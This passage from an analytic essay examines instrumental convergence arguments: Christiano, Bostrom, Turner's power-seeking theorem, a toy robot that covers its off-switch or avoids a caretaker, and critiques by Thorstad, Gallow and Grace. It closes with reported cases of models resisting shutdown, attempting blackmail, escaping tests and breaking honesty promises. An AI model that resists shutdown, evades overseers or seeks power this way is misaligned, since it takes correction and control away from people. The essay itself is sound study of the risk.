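Paul Christiano replied that a system can finish long tasks without wanting anything in the sense that matters for AI risk. For example, a simple program could repeatedly ask a model "What should I do next to get X?" and carry out the answers. If the model is very good at answering, the two together will get past obstacles and reach X. But the model would answer just as well about Y, so people can change what the system pursues by changing the question. Arguments for catastrophe depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument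 got most of its force from switching between definitions of "want".

This is a good reply to line 5, but it doesn't make the combined system harmless. If someone is about to unplug the computer, the program will send the model its usual question, and a model with no goals of its own may answer with a way to stop them. People would at least know where to find the goal, since it is written in the question. Real models are also less neutral than the one Christiano imagined. GPT-OSS-20B tried to get useless keys that no prompt had mentioned.

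Line 6 also requires the assumption that the system can recognise a threat to its operation. A chess program keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent plays, but it does nothing if the opponent tips over the board, because its search covers only legal moves.

Agents have since become much better at long tasks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that by 2025 coding agents could automate software tasks that took hours. These agents keep returning to their targets, as Soares expected. There is much less evidence that they carry goals of their own from one unrelated task to the next, so line 5 is still in dispute.

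### Means to almost any end

The other argument goes back to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom called its central idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with many different final goals have reason to use the same means. His list of such means includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. The argument for danger goes like this:

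1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. Whatever its goal, the agent is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal and has more resources.
3. So a capable agent will pursue these things.
4. People can switch the agent off or change its goal, and they use resources that it could use.
5. So a capable agent with almost any goal will come into conflict with people, and if it is capable enough it will take control from them.

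*Instrumental Convergence*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares agents with different goals to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all stop for fuel. On this view, an AI needs no instinct for self-preservation, because it can work out that it won't achieve its goals if it doesn't survive. It would be dangerous because it is indifferent to people, not because it is malicious.

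Suppose a caretaker sometimes switches off robots he sees crossing the hall with a key. The engineer adds this to the table of the robot with the key, along with a one-step action that covers the robot's own switch. The robot then picks the plan with the highest score. A plan scores 100 points for reaching the laboratory, minus 1 for each step.

If the caretaker stops the robot on 20% of trips, the 7-step route with the key is worth 0.8 × 100 − 7, or 73 points. If the robot covers its switch first, the route is worth 100 − 8, or 92. Going round by the courtyard is worth 100 − 10, or 90. So the robot covers its switch, although its goal doesn't mention survival. If the engineer deletes the caretaker from the table, the robot leaves the switch alone. It also leaves the switch alone if the caretaker stops it on only one trip in 200, because the route is then worth 92.5 with the switch uncovered,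 compared with 92 if the robot covers it.

Suppose the engineer notices the covered switch and subtracts 50 points for covering it. The robot still gains by avoiding the caretaker, so it goes round by the courtyard, where he never looks. She could instead award 100 points for being stopped, so that the robot loses nothing when the caretaker switches it off. The robot would then take the key route with its switch uncovered, for 93 points. But if it expected the caretaker within a few steps, it might stand in the hall and wait for him.

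### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle whether the worry was just anthropomorphism, as some researchers had suggested.

The theorem is about a Markov decision process, which is a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the chance of arriving in any other state depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. An optimal policy is one that gets the highest possible total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

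power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. R(*s*) is subtracted because the agent can't affect the reward for the state it is already in. The fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

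Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A permanently switched-off agent stays in one state, so its power is the average of one such number, which is 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two spots in a room will settle in the better one. The average of the higher of two such numbers is 2/3, so this agent has more power.

Turner and colleagues then proved that if one action leaves open every option that another does and more, the first is optimal for at least as many reward functions. To see what "most reward functions" means here, suppose an agent cares only about whether it ends up off, by the window or at the desk. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Being off gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. If the room had nine spots instead of two, staying on would be best in nine cases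 out of ten.

The theorem holds whatever probabilities someone assigns to the reward functions, as long as they consider every way of swapping rewards between states. It assumes the agent acts optimally, which no real system does in a complicated world. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power. They do conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

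*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two later extensions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally and considered any decision-maker that someone could direct toward many different goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent that learns a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. These results describe tendencies across many possible goals, so they don't show what any particular agent will do. Turner later argued that training doesn't make reward a system's goal, which is another reason to be careful when applying the results to trained networks.

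### What a count of goals can show

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the theorem to a thought experiment that replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, by the same count Dreamland is best for eight goals out of ten.

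If this result is right, AI is easy to make safe, because most agents would choose to go to Dreamland and count sheep. Someone who rejects it will probably say that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as no different from being off, but then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will choose. Thorstad is sympathetic to this second answer, and it seems right, because the number of states in a place depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

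Thorstad also doubts that the swapped goals are real possibilities. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but nobody would say he narrowly missed becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more swaps that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

This is a strong objection to estimating the danger by counting goals. But it doesn't remove the danger, because the goals that training produces may give agents more reason to survive than random goals would. Developers mostly reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent can't finish a task while it is switched off. The robot, for example, covered its switch because of an ordinary errand. Developers could also reward agents for letting people stop them, and whether an agent resisted being stopped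 would then depend on how well that training had worked.

### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks what she is likely to choose if she is perfectly rational.

He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time that he values more. Similarly, covering its switch would have made the robot safer even when the caretaker rarely came by, but it wasn't worth the step. The argument for danger depends on the claim about pursuit, which Bostrom infers from the claim about usefulness.

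Gallow proves that if Sia has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one. When she has more options, he finds three weak biases. One is towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias has no obvious connection with survival or resources, and new technology may even leave more to chance.

Another bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. There are three possible results: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If she is equally likely to rank each of them highest, there is a two-in-three chance that her favourite is one in which she keeps her desires.

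The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day for five days and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She will wait on the first day unless the first prize is the one she wants most, so she waits four times out of five. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result. But Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this isn't a bias towards survival. If Sia refuses to play, the game ends and she lives. Each time she plays and survives, she gets to choose again. All else being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

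A bias toward a choice also doesn't necessarily make it likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will almost certainly pick neither. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis has grains of truth but is "mostly false".

Gallow's result depends on how many things Sia can care about. Because her desires are drawn at random, she may have strong preferences about every detail of how something happens, and so may hate a useful act for its own sake. An agent trained to get things done probably cares about far fewer details, so an act's usefulness would have more influence on its choices. Gallow thinks we need empirical work on what desires, if any, AI systems will have.

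*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler 2025) disputes even goal preservation. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what rationality requires. But the robot compares plans by whether they end with it in the laboratory, and a plan that begins by deleting that goal will usually end with it somewhere else. The robot will therefore avoid such plans while it still has the goal, whether or not choosing one would be irrational.

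### Drives that came from evolution

Many critics think the expectation that capable agents will seek survival or power comes from mistaking AI for an animal. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich hold that drives for survival and dominance come from evolution, not from intelligence. Animals that didn't try to stay alive left fewer descendants, and in many social species, animals that never competed for rank did too. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching goals, and it doesn't supply the goals. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without seeking power. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility.

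The critics are right that a drive to dominate doesn't follow from intelligence. Bostrom would agree, because he claims that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so it need not want power for its own sake. He and the critics disagree about whether it would seek power as a means to other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, also from the book's companion, that an AI will probably not have human emotions, and that it will act as if it wants things because "want-like behavior helps with winning". A chess program protects its king without fearing its loss. They also warn against "mechanomorphism", the assumption that AI must be rigid and thoughtless because it is a machine.

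The argument from evolution does support a different prediction, that an agent valuing survival only as a means to completing its task should accept shutdown when the task is finished or when a replacement will do it just as well. A frightened animal, by contrast, struggles even when its death would help its offspring or when nothing is left for it to do. The agent would therefore be easier to live with than an equally capable animal, although it could be just as dangerous in the middle of a task.

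Such drives could also come from sources other than evolution. Language models learn from text in which nearly every character wants to live and many want power. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning and the character a model adopts could make it seek power without reasoning about whether power would serve its goals. Such a model might be very good at hacking but poor at judging whether a plan could work, so it could do serious damage in an attempt to gain power that had no chance of success. Taylor expects this risk to arrive before the risk from agents that seek power rationally. If he is right, a proof that power isn't a rational means to most goals would not rule out dangerous power-seeking.

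### How far an agent would go

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money, for example, would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people are like this, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

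A warning about catastrophe depends on the third claim, which is true of an agent that has a single goal and always takes the best available way of achieving it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls such an agent a utility maximiser and points out that "goal-directed" covers many systems that aren't like this. A thermostat is at one end of her range, and one that also opens and closes the windows is further along. A system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, funding research and building a mining empire is near the other end. A person falls somewhere in between.

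Grace imagines a system made of a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do so. An AI that makes plans for a shop's profits could likewise think about forecasts and competitors without ever considering whether to manipulate the whole population, because it didn't learn to do that kind of thing. The period a goal covers also matters. A chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game has no reason to raise money for better training.

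Grace also doubts that the market will push AI to the far end of the range. Companies want systems that will pursue a given objective, but not in ways that cause trouble. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who try to help the company in surprising ways. However, the harm may fall on people who aren't customers, so Grace expects companies to build systems with more agency than would be best for society. Competition may also reward whoever gives an agent the most freedom, and the persistence that makes an agent useful on long tasks also takes it past obstacles.

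Some theorists expect systems to become more like utility maximisers on their own, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Grace gives an example in which this fails. An agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it values oranges and lowers them to the level of pears, but its preferences still run in a circle. Small repairs therefore don't have to produce consistency, though we can't infer from this example how often they would.

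In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026), a writer known as Arepo, who disclaims expertise, goes further than any of these critics. Arepo argues that people have used the idea so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction, that its definition probably can't be fixed, and that the best reading Arepo can find is a poor model of how AI behaves. The complaint about loose use is fair, since Bostrom's own statement of the idea doesn't separate what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue. But Gallow and Thorstad have each split the idea into claims that are clear enough to argue about, and some of them are true, so "ambiguous" seems a better description than "incoherent".

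Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written partly as a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for exceptions themselves. They say that dangerous means are useful for "almost" any goal, and that an AI that deeply cared about people is possible, but they doubt that anyone knows how to build one.

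### Hinton's warning and the evidence so far

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, explained the danger of AI in September 2026 through the subgoals it might adopt. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton still worries that a much smarter AI would often take control away from us "because that's the way to get stuff done". He says AI systems are at present mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they have, not with our wellbeing.

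Thorstad makes a similar point about understanding. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave good moral reasons. This counts against the idea that an AI would misread its instructions so badly. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because models' answers about themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour. An agent could also understand what people meant and still do something else, as the o3 snapshot did when it broke its promise to be honest.

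Researchers have seen agents do some of the things on Bostrom's list. In several tests, models have interfered with attempts to switch them off, though researchers at Google DeepMind found that ambiguous instructions explained much of one of these results. Ma reports that an AI has also tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened its task. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026 acquired resources and internet access and investigated their own mortality.

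Those observations fit more than one explanation. An agent that gathers computing power may need it for its task, may be repeating something that training rewarded, or may be acting like a character it has read about. An experimenter could give the agent all the computing power the task can use and see whether it keeps collecting more. She could also tell it, truthfully, that another copy will finish the work after it shuts down. If it was resisting shutdown only because of the work, it should then stop.
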